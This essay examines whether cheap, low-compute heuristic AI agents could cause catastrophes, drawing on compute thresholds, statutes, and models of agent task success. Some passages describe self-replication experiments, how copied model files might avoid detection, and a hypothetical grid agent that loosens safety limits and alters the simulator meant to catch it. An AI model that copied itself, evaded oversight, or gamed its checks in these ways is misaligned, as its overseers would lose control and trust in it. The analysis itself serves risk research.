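# The skeptical case against catastrophic risk from cheap heuristic agents

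## What cheap heuristic agents are, and what would count as a catastrophe

A cheap heuristic agent is an AI agent that runs on little computing power and works by simple rules, feedback from its surroundings and repeated attempts. Most writing on catastrophic risk from AI concerns much larger systems, which a handful of companies train and run in datacenters. Some researchers think this leaves a gap, and fear that a small program that probes, reacts and tries again might do very great harm without being very clever. Skeptics reply that errors accumulate over long tasks, that defenders adapt, that the difficult steps of a catastrophic plan need a far stronger model, and that an agent collecting money or machines gets noticed. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what people mean by "cheap", "heuristic" and "catastrophe", so this section defines those terms first.

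### Models, agents and the line for low compute

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). Training uses example text to adjust the numbers inside the function, called parameters, until its predictions are good. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, which the developer does once. Inference compute is the number of operations the finished model uses each time it runs, and whoever runs it pays for them.

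Both depend on the size of the model, and engineers use two rules of thumb. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text:

- training compute ≈ 6 × N × D operations
- inference compute ≈ 2 × N operations per token

Training a model with 9 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 10^24 operations, and running it takes about 18 billion operations for every token it reads or writes.

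On its own, a model only produces text. It becomes an agent when somebody adds software, called a harness, that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The model writes a command, the harness carries it out and feeds the result back as new text, and the model writes the next command. If a command fails, the result is usually an error message, often with a fairly good explanation of what went wrong, so the model doesn't have to work that out in advance.

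*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a position paper from the research organisation RAND, defines low-compute models as those with under 30 billion parameters, because such models increasingly run on low-cost hardware. At the usual precision of two bytes per parameter, a 30-billion-parameter model takes up 60 gigabytes, more than a consumer graphics card holds. Quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely, can cut this to half a byte per parameter, or about 15 gigabytes in total. High-end consumer cards have 24 or 32 gigabytes, which leaves some room, though not a lot, for the text the agent is working on. A 9-billion-parameter model quantized the same way takes up under 5 gigabytes and fits on a decent laptop. Models with under about 30 billion parameters are therefore nearly the same set as models that can run on one graphics processor.

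Low-compute models are defined by hardware rather than ability, so the models in the category improve while the definition stays the same. Puri surveyed benchmark records and found that the model size needed for one fixed score had fallen about tenfold in a year. He concedes that benchmarks overstate what models can do, but the direction of the trend is not in doubt. Any claim that low-compute models cannot do something therefore needs a date.

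A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, and it normally needs a datacenter. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Many low-compute models are open-weight, but some open-weight models have hundreds of billions of parameters and are too large to run on a gaming computer.

### How little computation can look like intelligence

In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, described an ant crossing a beach. The ant heads roughly for home and steps around whatever blocks it, so the ripples and pebbles put many turns in its path. Someone who saw only a plot of the path might think the ant had an elaborate plan. Simon concluded that the ant is simple and that most of the complexity in its path comes from the beach. He thought much the same might be true of people.

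Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built machines along these lines in the 1980s. The typical robot of the period used its sensors to build an internal map, planned a route on it and then moved. This was slow, and the map went out of date as soon as someone moved a chair. Brooks connected sensing directly to action, in layers. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and higher ones gave it somewhere to go. No layer held a full map. Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, because it is always current and the robot only has to look. One robot from his laboratory, Herbert, collected drink cans from offices. The layer that lined its body up with a can sent no signal to the arm, which began to reach whenever the wheels stopped turning. To an observer, Herbert seemed to spot a can, drive up to it and decide to grab it, but no part of the robot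 represented that sequence.

The right-hand rule for getting out of a maze is another example. The walker keeps their right hand on the wall and keeps walking. They need no map, memory or idea of where the exit is, only the touch of the wall at each step. If all the walls connect to the outer boundary, the walker gets out after walking each corridor at most twice. But if they start beside a block of wall that is separate from the rest, they circle it forever. Trying again doesn't help, because the rule produces the same moves on every lap.

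A heuristic is a rule like this, easy to apply and good enough in most of the places where people use it. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues, who studied how people decide with little information, call the fit between a heuristic and its surroundings ecological rationality. On their account, nobody can judge whether right-hand-on-the-wall is a good rule without knowing which mazes it will be used in.

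Both sides of the dispute about AI can draw on this work. If feedback from the environment can substitute for computation, a small model in a good harness may achieve more than its size suggests. Computer systems are unusually rich in feedback, since nearly every action returns a status, a listing or an error. But neither the ant nor Herbert faced an opponent. The ant gets across the beach partly because nobody rearranges it to stop ants, and Herbert worked in offices where nobody was hiding the cans.

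### Cheap to train, cheap to run, simple in its reasoning

A system can have some of these properties without the others, though people often conflate them. The table below includes a classic computer worm, which is a program that copies itself from machine to machine through flaws its programmer already knew about. The figures for the two models are rough.

| System | Cost of training | Cost of running | Reasoning |
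|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | None; an engineer sets the rule | Next to nothing | One comparison: is the room colder than the setting? |
| Classic computer worm | None; a programmer writes it | A sliver of each machine it occupies | A fixed list of steps, much the same on every machine |
| Agent on a 9-billion-parameter model | About 10^24 operations, or one to two million dollars of rented chips | One consumer graphics card or a good laptop | Reads results, writes new commands, changes approach after a failure |
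| Frontier agent | Above 10^26 operations | Datacenter hardware | Plans, checks and revises over long tasks |

The dollar figure assumes that a datacenter chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for two dollars an hour, so training took roughly 700,000 chip-hours. That is expensive by everyday standards, but the small model is cheap for its user because someone else paid for the training and then gave the files away. The full cost may be higher, because developers often make small models by distillation, which means training them on the outputs of a much larger model. Some of the small model's abilities then depend on a training run that cost a hundred times as much.

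The 9-billion-parameter agent's reasoning is complex compared with a worm's, and its eighteen billion operations per token give it a good deal of flexibility. It is a heuristic agent because it gets results by trying something, reading what comes back and trying something else, with little planning. A frontier model in a crude enough loop would also be a heuristic agent, but not a cheap one.

Whether an agent is cheap to run also depends on how many attempts it makes. A thousand attempts of ten thousand tokens each come to ten million tokens, which one consumer graphics card can process in a few hours by running many attempts in parallel. Repeated attempts are therefore a realistic strategy for someone with one computer, and the compute needed for a single attempt is a poor guide to how much an agent on that machine can do.

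### The worry at its strongest

*Consider the humble rock*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the basic intuition that harm tends to come from the least powerful thing that can cause it, because everyone has access to such things. Bottles and bricks are far more common weapons in street fights than the knives people prepare for. Ordinary medicines are a much likelier cause of poisoning than cyanide, though cyanide is what people imagine. The essay criticizes people in AI safety for focusing mostly on very competent systems.

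This seems right about how often harm occurs, but it is weaker about how large a single harm can get, which is what matters for catastrophe. Many fights with bottles are still separate fights. For the worry to hold, something must join many small acts into one large harm. Software could do this, since a program can copy itself and a thousand copies can do the same thing on the same afternoon.

The case for catastrophic risk goes roughly like this. Cheap heuristic agents are numerous, or soon will be, because any number of people can run the same files, and only one of those users has to be malicious or careless. The agents are also hard to recall. A company that serves a model from its own datacenter can monitor requests, close accounts and withdraw the model, but nobody can withdraw a file from a hundred thousand private disks. And the agents fall outside the rules that governments have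 written for dangerous AI, because those rules mostly apply to models trained with a lot of compute.

Regulators had decent reasons for choosing training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three. A large training run is detectable because it needs buildings and a lot of electricity, governments can exclude people from it by controlling the sale of advanced chips, and its operations can be counted. These properties are much weaker for a low-compute agent at work. BLOOM, a large open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, by Ansari's figures. A consumer graphics card running at its full 450 watts takes about eleven months to use that much. Anyone can buy the card in a shop. Its operations can still be counted in principle, but the monitoring that Ansari rates as most readily available relies on cloud providers' records,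 which do not cover computers that people own.

The best-known compute threshold is the European Union's. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. By the rule of thumb above, a 30-billion-parameter model crosses the threshold only after training on about 56 trillion tokens of text. Developers of open-weight models reported training sets of roughly 15 to 40 trillion tokens in 2024 and 2025, so a model at the very top of the low-compute range can come near the threshold, while a 9-billion-parameter model stays far below it. The Act does not automatically classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but the European Commission can designate it as one, and providers of all general-purpose models have some lighter duties.

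The American state laws set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. A 30-billion-parameter model would have to train on about 560 trillion tokens to reach it. California enacted its Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, it covers about five to eight companies. In the statute's findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, the legislature says it wants to spare smaller companies behind the frontier. It adds that models behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and may need further legislation. Companies that the law covers may report incidents with their smaller models but are not required to.

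New York's RAISE Act came closer to covering some small models before it was amended. The version the legislature first passed, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than five million dollars. At the rough prices used above, a 9-billion-parameter model would still have been exempt, but a 30-billion-parameter model with a very large training set could have been covered. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the governor signed that version on December 19, 2025, and an amendment on March 27, 2026. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has no distillation clause and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

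None of this shows that the thresholds are a mistake. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) called training compute a "very imperfect proxy for risk" but still recommended it as a first filter, because a developer can measure it early. The model's capabilities should then determine how much caution it needs. The problem is the systems that fall below the threshold. Lowering it would not easily fix this, because Puri found that ordinary workloads, such as transcribing speech for call centres and predicting protein structures, each used more computing than any of the harmful campaigns he had simulated. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also block those workloads.

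The part of the worry about rules is well supported. It shows that nobody is keeping watch at that level, but not that something catastrophic would happen there.

### Two thresholds of catastrophe

Koessler and colleagues define risk in the standard way, as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. A threshold for catastrophe fixes only the severity, so the dispute over cheap heuristic agents is about how likely they are to cause harm at least that severe. The answer depends greatly on the threshold, and two thresholds are worth distinguishing.

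The lower threshold comes from the statutes. California law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than one billion dollars in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acted without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. New York's amended act has the same figures and the same list. The earlier New York text required a hundred or more deaths or serious injuries, so anyone who looks up the RAISE Act may find either number.

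Read literally, these definitions rule out a catastrophe by cheap agents, because they count only harm that involves a frontier model. That exclusion comes from the scope of the two laws and is not evidence about what cheap agents can do. The laws' numerical thresholds are still useful without the frontier-model condition. Here, harm passes the legal threshold when a single incident kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or destroys more than a billion dollars of property, whatever software was behind it.

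Under both statutes, serious injuries count toward the total of fifty along with deaths, though summaries often mention only the deaths. The harm must come from one incident, so two thousand unrelated frauds of a million dollars each do not qualify, although they total two billion. Neither statute defines "incident" precisely enough to settle whether a program that spreads through ten thousand companies over three weeks has caused one incident or ten thousand, though the natural reading is probably one. New York's statute excludes falls in the value of shares. It is also unclear how far lost business counts as lost property. This could matter a lot, because estimates of the cost of a malware outbreak tend to include idle factories and staff time as well as ruined machines.

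The higher threshold, which no statute defines, is harm to civilisation as a whole. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, introducing the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), suggested that ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars in losses would clearly count as a global catastrophe, and that ten thousand deaths or ten billion dollars would not. Their upper figures serve here as the minimum for "civilisation-scale" harm. Human extinction or a collapse without recovery would be far worse. Even the minimum is two hundred thousand times the legal threshold in deaths and ten thousand times in dollars.

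The gap between the legal threshold and the civilisation-scale one is wide enough that a person can consistently reject the skeptical view at the first and accept it at the second. A quite stupid self-spreading program could conceivably pass the legal threshold by shutting down hospitals or shipping for a week, because such damage depends more on reach and speed than on planning. To kill ten million people, an agent would have to keep going for a long time while governments, companies and network operators worked to stop it, or get through technical steps that defeat most human experts, and skeptics expect cheap agents to fail at both.

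## The skeptical argument, premise by premise

The skeptical argument below is a reconstruction. Its parts come from different authors, most of whom were writing about something else.

1. A catastrophe requires a long chain of actions, nearly all of which must succeed.
2. Some of those actions must succeed against people and systems that notice the agent and respond to it.
3. At least one of them is a hard step, which low-compute models cannot do reliably and which more attempts do not fix.
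4. The plan takes more computing power, money or access than the agent has at the start, so it must acquire the rest.
5. A cheap heuristic agent fails to meet at least one of these requirements.
6. Therefore cheap heuristic agents do not cause catastrophes.

The argument is valid. A catastrophe needs all four things, so the skeptic only has to be right that the agent lacks one of them.

The first four premises cover every catastrophe, though, and there are many ways to cause one. A program that did all its damage in twenty minutes might finish before any defender responded, and premise 2 would then be false for that case. The skeptic can answer that the program would still lack something else it needs, perhaps the ability to complete a hard step. To refute the argument, a critic therefore has to do more than find an exception to one premise, and must describe a route to catastrophe along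 which a cheap agent meets every requirement that applies.

Premise 3 comes close to assuming the conclusion. If a hard step is by definition something low-compute models can't do, then any plan that contains one is beyond them, and premise 5 adds nothing. The argument then depends entirely on whether catastrophic plans contain such steps, and showing that they do requires naming the steps and testing small models on them.

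Premise 5 is also ambiguous. An agent that fails 999 times in 1,000 fails in the ordinary sense, but the conclusion follows only if it fails every time, for everyone who runs it. The argument also covers only what an agent does by itself, and a person who supplies money, passwords or laboratory skill can remove a requirement the agent would otherwise have to meet.

### Three claims of different strength

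The conclusion that cheap heuristic agents do not cause catastrophes can mean that they cannot do so in principle, that they cannot do so with current kinds of models, or that they are less likely to do so than frontier systems. These claims need very different evidence.

The strong claim, that such agents cannot cause a catastrophe even in principle, would need something like a proof. It would have to establish a minimum amount of computation below which no program could carry out a catastrophic plan, however good its harness and however often it tried. Computer scientists have proved such minimums for well-defined problems such as sorting a list, but causing a catastrophe is not a well-defined problem. Simon's ant also suggests that the computation a task needs depends on the surroundings. A thermostat wired to a dam's floodgates, for example, could flood a valley. A defender of the strong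 claim therefore has to exclude surroundings where people have already set up most of what a catastrophe requires, and it isn't obvious where the exclusions should stop.

The middle claim is that cheap agents built on current models cannot cause catastrophic harm. This is an empirical claim about a particular time, and it needs tests of the best low-compute models available, in good harnesses, with many attempts and against defenders who respond. A model's failure is weak evidence unless the testers tried hard to make it succeed. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, remark in passing that AI systems of the 2010 level are incapable of causing catastrophic harm. They don't argue for this because 2010 is so far back, but the same claim about 2026 systems needs evidence.

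The weak claim is that catastrophe from cheap agents is less likely than catastrophe from frontier systems, and so a lower priority. Supporting it requires comparing the likelihood and severity of both risks. The claim can be true even if the risk from cheap agents is serious, as it would be if frontier systems had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in some decade and cheap agents had a 2 percent chance. Priority also depends on how much it costs to reduce each risk. If replacing insecure household devices removed half of the smaller risk for very little money, it might be sensible to do that first.

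### Who holds which part

Some researchers who are worried about AI risk also think that danger grows with compute. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody should build agents more capable than humans without first finding a way to make them safe. They write that more dangerous plans require more compute. They also argue that greater capability makes loss of control more likely, because an AI needs enough skill at things like cyberattacks and deception to free itself, and more severe, because abilities such as designing biological weapons or controlling robots let an AI that is already loose do more damage.

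This supports only the weak claim, because risk can rise with compute and still be considerable when compute is low. Bengio and colleagues also list ways to make an agent less dangerous, including narrowing its knowledge, limiting its actions and keeping it from planning far ahead. A cheap heuristic agent plans little, but a 9-billion-parameter language model contains information about nearly every subject, and an internet connection gives it many possible actions. Bengio and colleagues also warn against assuming that confining an AI to the internet restricts it severely.

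In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) trace catastrophe to "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence". In their mathematical model, a designer's preferences over outcomes are too complex to write down, so the agent maximises a simplified score. An agent that knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes is like a robot with an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there. An agent that knows its environment perfectly but maximises an arbitrary score may rearrange the world into something nobody would want. They set the threshold for catastrophe between these two levels of performance.

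Their main theorem gives the least information about the designer's preferences that the score must contain if a fully capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

information needed ≥ (1 / p) × D

Here p is the chance that a capable agent can bring about the most attainable outcome if it tries. D measures how far the result of maximising an arbitrary score is from the threshold, and it grows as that result gets worse. A specific outcome is usually very unlikely to be attainable, so p is tiny and the designer has to identify a huge number of safe alternatives. The authors suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. They also prove that an agent with the right limits on its capability can do better than one acting blindly, even when its score contains little information.

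The main example is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get a single change accepted. A very capable agent rewarded for reducing outages might loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator meant to catch such mistakes. These changes could cause a catastrophic blackout.

This helps the skeptics less than it seems to. The theorem assumes that blind action is harmless, and the robot and the grid are illustrations, not tests. The model also assumes a well-meaning designer, while much of the worry about cheap agents concerns users who want to do damage. A cheap heuristic agent doesn't act blindly, so it belongs somewhere between the robot on the floor and the superintelligence, and none of the theorems shows where in that range harm begins. Loosening a safety limit on the grid immediately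 reduces outages, so an agent that merely tried one setting after another might discover this too, if it had access to them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, emphasize opponents and resources. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They expect capability to increase indefinitely, but think society can stop it from turning into dangerous power, mostly with defences outside the model, such as email filters, hardened infrastructure, screening of orders for biological materials, and the checks institutions already apply to important decisions.

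Narayanan and Kapoor treat the agent that escapes and copies itself as a case of catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system causes a disaster by acting against the intent of its developer or user. They call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they cover, meaning that the risk may turn out to be zero when people know more. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either going to hit or not, and further measurement settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect agents that pursue a single score over a long period in the open world to be more ineffective than dangerous, and they mention a boat-racing program that circled forever collecting points instead of finishing the race. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan writes of preparedness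 for catastrophic risks in general, "We have work to do but we're on track."

Their case depends little on compute. They think governments cannot confine AI capabilities to a few organisations, because better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost. They also point out that a fraud campaign may consist of individually harmless steps, such as reading public profiles and writing a persuasive email. The harm comes from combining them, which happens only in the attacker's own code. If a small model can do each step, premise 3 is false for that kind of harm, though fraud is far less severe than a catastrophe.

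The essay's argument that organisations will make a system prove itself on minor tasks before trusting it with consequential decisions does not apply very well to cheap agents. It is a good reason not to worry much about a badly designed office assistant, but a criminal can run a program without any organisation trusting it first. The AI Futures Project's reply to the essay, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes several of its theses, including the claim that control is enough without alignment. That dispute is mainly about much stronger systems, and defences that fail against a superintelligence may still work against an agent running on a laptop.

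The most direct challenge to premise 3 comes from Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They imagine one developer who always spends $1,000 on training, and a leading developer who starts with the same amount but spends about 3.6 times as much each year. They measure quality by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token of text on average, and use an existing formula:

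loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the training compute, and extra compute cannot bring the loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute removes only about 30 percent of the loss above that floor. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms together give both developers nearly four times as much effective compute per dollar every year. With these figures, the gap in loss between the developers widens to about 0.20 after a little over three years and then shrinks. After ten years it is about 0.09, although the leading developer is by then spending about $340 million.

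The data support this only in part. Gundlach and colleagues found that models sold at a fixed low price were catching up with the best models on a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. When they compared models by parameter count, which is the relevant measure for low-compute models, the gap seemed to be constant or growing, though they considered the data inconclusive. The empirical support is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests.

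A shrinking gap between small and frontier models would affect the premises differently. If a hard step needs some fixed level of ability, small models may reach that level however capable frontier models become. If an agent has to beat a defender who uses a frontier model, the gap matters. Gundlach and colleagues are much less sure of convergence in competitive settings, where each side looks for situations the other handles badly and a tiny difference in loss may decide who wins. They also find that large models keep their advantage longer on tasks that need several correct answers in a row. Their paper therefore weakens premise 3 while giving some support to premises 1 and 2.

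### The size-capability dilemma

Premise 5 depends on a cheap heuristic agent always failing somewhere. The best reason to expect this is that an agent capable enough to carry out a catastrophic plan needs a large model, which is hard to move and hide, while an agent small enough to hide isn't capable enough to carry out the plan.

Outside experts make the skeptical case about large models in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* (2026). They were commenting on an experiment in which Palisade Research instructed models to copy themselves across a chain of deliberately vulnerable machines. Some succeeded, and one expert put the size of the copied model file at about 119 gigabytes. The experts said that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them, Jeff Watkins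 of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently replicate itself feasibly because it needs too many resources.

The evidence about small models comes from Anthropic's own experiments, reported in The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* (2026). Models with under 30 billion parameters could do the individual steps of copying themselves onto household internet devices, but they struggled to complete the whole sequence. Some stronger models completed it in simplified tests with part of the security removed.

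The dilemma holds as long as the smallest model able to carry out the plan is larger than the largest model able to run unnoticed. Better training narrows the gap by reducing the size the plan requires, and better consumer hardware narrows it by increasing the size that can run unnoticed. The dilemma also assumes that a large model is easy to notice. This is plausible when the model has to spread to machines whose owners are watching, but a large model on a rented server may look like any other customer's.

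One way out of the dilemma is for capable models to become smaller. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic expects small models to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. This is one company's extrapolation, and a catastrophic plan would require more than replication, but if the forecast is right, this side of the dilemma could soon stop holding.

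The other option is to combine models of different sizes. Small agents could do the routine work on many machines and consult a large model only for the hard steps, or a large model could write a plan once and leave small ones to carry it out. Engineers already combine models this way for ordinary purposes. In speculative sampling, which Gundlach and colleagues discuss, a small model drafts most of the text and a large one corrects it, and this saves money because the two agree on most tokens. But the large model still has to check the drafts, so the technique doesn't remove the need for one.

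A mixed group's need for a large model is a weakness that a lone small agent lacks. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company can see the group's requests and cut them off. If the group runs the model itself, it needs hardware powerful enough to do so. A group that consults a large model constantly is also no longer cheap, so it would be a poor example of the original worry. The skeptical case is harder to make against a group that needs the large model only once or twice.

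### Four barriers that may not be independent

A skeptic doesn't have to be certain of any one premise. Suppose each of the four requirements is a barrier with a 70 percent chance of holding against the cheap agents of a given year. If the barriers are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 percent. If they always hold or fail together, the chance is 30 percent, which is about 37 times higher even though the estimate for each barrier is the same.

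Dung and Mai make the same point about AI safety methods. If ten methods each have a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent and 10 percent if they are perfectly correlated.

Even a little dependence among the barriers changes the answer. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the four barriers all hold or all fail together, and they are otherwise independent, the chance that all four fail is about 3.7 percent, more than four times what it would be if they were fully independent.

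The 70 percent has to mean uncertainty about whether a barrier holds at all, like the astronomers' uncertainty about the asteroid. If it were the chance of stopping each separate attempt, four such barriers would not protect anyone for long, because an agent with a 0.8 percent chance of success per attempt would get through after about 120 attempts on average.

One gain in capability may weaken several barriers, so they can fail together. If next year's low-compute model is better at noticing that something has gone wrong and choosing a sensible response, it will leave fewer errors uncorrected in a long chain of actions and cope better when a defender changes the surroundings. It may also manage some steps that used to be hard and find less conspicuous ways to get resources. If this lowers each barrier's chance of holding from 70 to 50 percent, the chance that all four fail rises from 0.8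 to 6.3 percent, even if the barriers are otherwise independent. Similarly, in a theoretical analysis of seven alignment techniques, Dung and Mai found that extreme or sudden gains in capability could defeat four of them, and a fifth case was unclear. Those techniques are mostly ways of training models, so the result doesn't transfer to defences against cheap agents, but a single gain in capability might still weaken several of those defences.

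The size-capability dilemma has the opposite effect. If an agent can get past the hard steps only by using a larger model, and a larger model is easier to detect, then overcoming one barrier strengthens another. In the extreme case, the four barriers never fail together, and the risk is zero instead of 0.8 percent. But if cheap agents improve at the same size, through better training or better harnesses, the barriers are likely to weaken together.

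## Why errors compound over long tasks

The length of a catastrophic plan matters to the skeptical argument because small chances of failure multiply. If an agent has probability p of getting each step right, and all n steps must go right, its chance of finishing is

success = pⁿ

An agent that gets 99 percent of its steps right will finish a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts.

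Solving for n gives the longest task the agent can finish at a chosen success rate s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has a 50 percent chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9 percent, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives this result and emphasizes the optimistic implication that small gains in accuracy can greatly extend the tasks an agent can complete. Here, a gain of 0.9 percentage points would barely show on a single-step test, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. Compounding is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a weak agent can complete long tasks today, but it gives little assurance that next year's agents will fail too.

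The formula assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, and that the agent never recovers from a mistake. Relaxing these assumptions can raise or lower the result considerably.

An agent with the same average accuracy can finish a long task more often if its errors are concentrated in certain runs instead of being independent. If it understands the task and makes no mistakes in half of its runs, but gets each step right 98 percent of the time in the other half, its average accuracy is 99 percent and it finishes 1,000 steps in about half of its runs. With independent errors at the same average, it would almost never finish. Uneven difficulty between steps has the opposite effect. If 99 steps always succeed and one hard step succeeds 1 percent of the time, the average is again about 99 percent, but the agent finishes the 100-step task 1 percent of the time, compared with 37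 percent if every step were equally reliable.

Recovering from mistakes probably matters most. If the agent notices and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes before they do any damage, its effective error rate falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent per step, and its chance of finishing 1,000 steps rises from 0.004 percent to 37 percent. People also rely on correcting mistakes to finish long tasks, as when a carpenter recuts a board.

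### Ord's half-life

The formula is hard to apply to real work because nobody agrees on what counts as one step. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, avoids the problem by measuring a task's length as the time a skilled human takes to do it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents on METR's tasks and fitted a curve for each agent relating its chance of success to the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which an agent's curve crosses 50 percent. It measures how difficult a task the agent can do, not how long the agent takes, so an agent with a one-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a human an hour.

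The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation for these curves. In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, the hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. Ord suggested that an agent's hazard rate is constant, like that of a radioactive atom. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

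S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

where T50 is the 50 percent time horizon, which works as a half-life. Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50 percent chance of doing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model also implies that the 80 percent horizon should be about a third of the 50 percent horizon, the 90 percent horizon about a seventh and the 99 percent horizon about a seventieth. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the data, Kwa and colleagues estimated 59 minutes at 50 percent and 15 minutes at 80 percent. That ratio is about a quarter rather than the predicted third, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the measurements.

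Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that current agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He did not apply the model to catastrophes, and he warned that it might not hold for other sets of tasks. If it did apply to catastrophes, the skeptics' case would be much stronger. A plan ten times as long as an agent's horizon would succeed about once in a thousand attempts, and a plan a hundred times as long would succeed about once in 10^30, too rarely for any realistic number of attempts to make up for.

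The original data already included one piece of evidence against a constant hazard rate. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate would give them about a 6 percent chance on 12-hour tasks. They actually succeeded more than 20 percent of the time. Ord thought people might be better at correcting subtasks that had gone wrong, though he also noted that combining testers of different ability could produce the same pattern.

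### Hazard rates that fall

Gus Hamilton then reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull distribution, which adds one number to Ord's model:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

The shape parameter k controls how the hazard rate changes during a task. With k equal to 1 the hazard rate is constant, as in Ord's model. With k above 1 it rises, as in ageing machinery, and with k below 1 it falls, so an agent far into a task is less likely to fail in the next minute than one that has just started. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. It was mostly about 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for humans. At these values, each time the time spent on a task grows tenfold, the hazard rate falls to about 40 percent of its earlier value for an AI agent and about 23 percent for a human.

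Ord withdrew his hypothesis on February 4, 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He changed his mind because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

The table compares the curves at several task lengths. Its last row uses a log-logistic curve, the kind METR fits, with a slope of about 0.6, the average in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). On that curve, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a little under half.

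| Curve | A tenth of T50 | T50 | 10 × T50 | 100 × T50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 93% | 50% | 0.1% | About 1 in 10^30 |
| Weibull, AI agents (k = 0.6) | 84% | 50% | 6% | 0.002% |
| Weibull, humans (k = 0.37) | 74% | 50% | 20% | 2% |
| Log-logistic, AI agents | 88% | 50% | 12% | 2% |

At ten times the horizon, changing k from 1 to 0.6 makes success about 65 times as likely. It also makes the agent less reliable on short tasks. At a tenth of the horizon, the agent fails 16 percent of the time instead of 7 percent. The 6 percent success rate at ten times the horizon, which assumes k is 0.6, is uncertain. *On economics of ASI agents*, a forum post, uses Hamilton's results to estimate when a dangerous autonomous agent could cover its own costs. It gives a range for k of 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models. At 0.9, success at ten times the horizon is only 0.4 percent.

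The log-logistic curve fits METR's data only slightly better than the Weibull, because the two nearly coincide in the middle, where agents sometimes succeed and sometimes fail and the data are most informative. They differ much more for very long and very short tasks. In the table, an agent facing a task a hundred times its horizon is about a thousand times as likely to succeed on one curve as on the other. For short tasks, Ord notes that the Weibull gives a 99 percent horizon one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic does. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he considers it more plausible in advance of the data, but he thinks the better lesson is that nobody knows which curve is right.

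More data could settle this, but collecting it would be expensive. Telling a 2 percent chance from a 0.002 percent chance takes hundreds of runs on very long tasks, and METR has few such tasks. The suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) contains 228 tasks, of which 31 take a human eight hours or more. METR has measured human times for only five of those 31.

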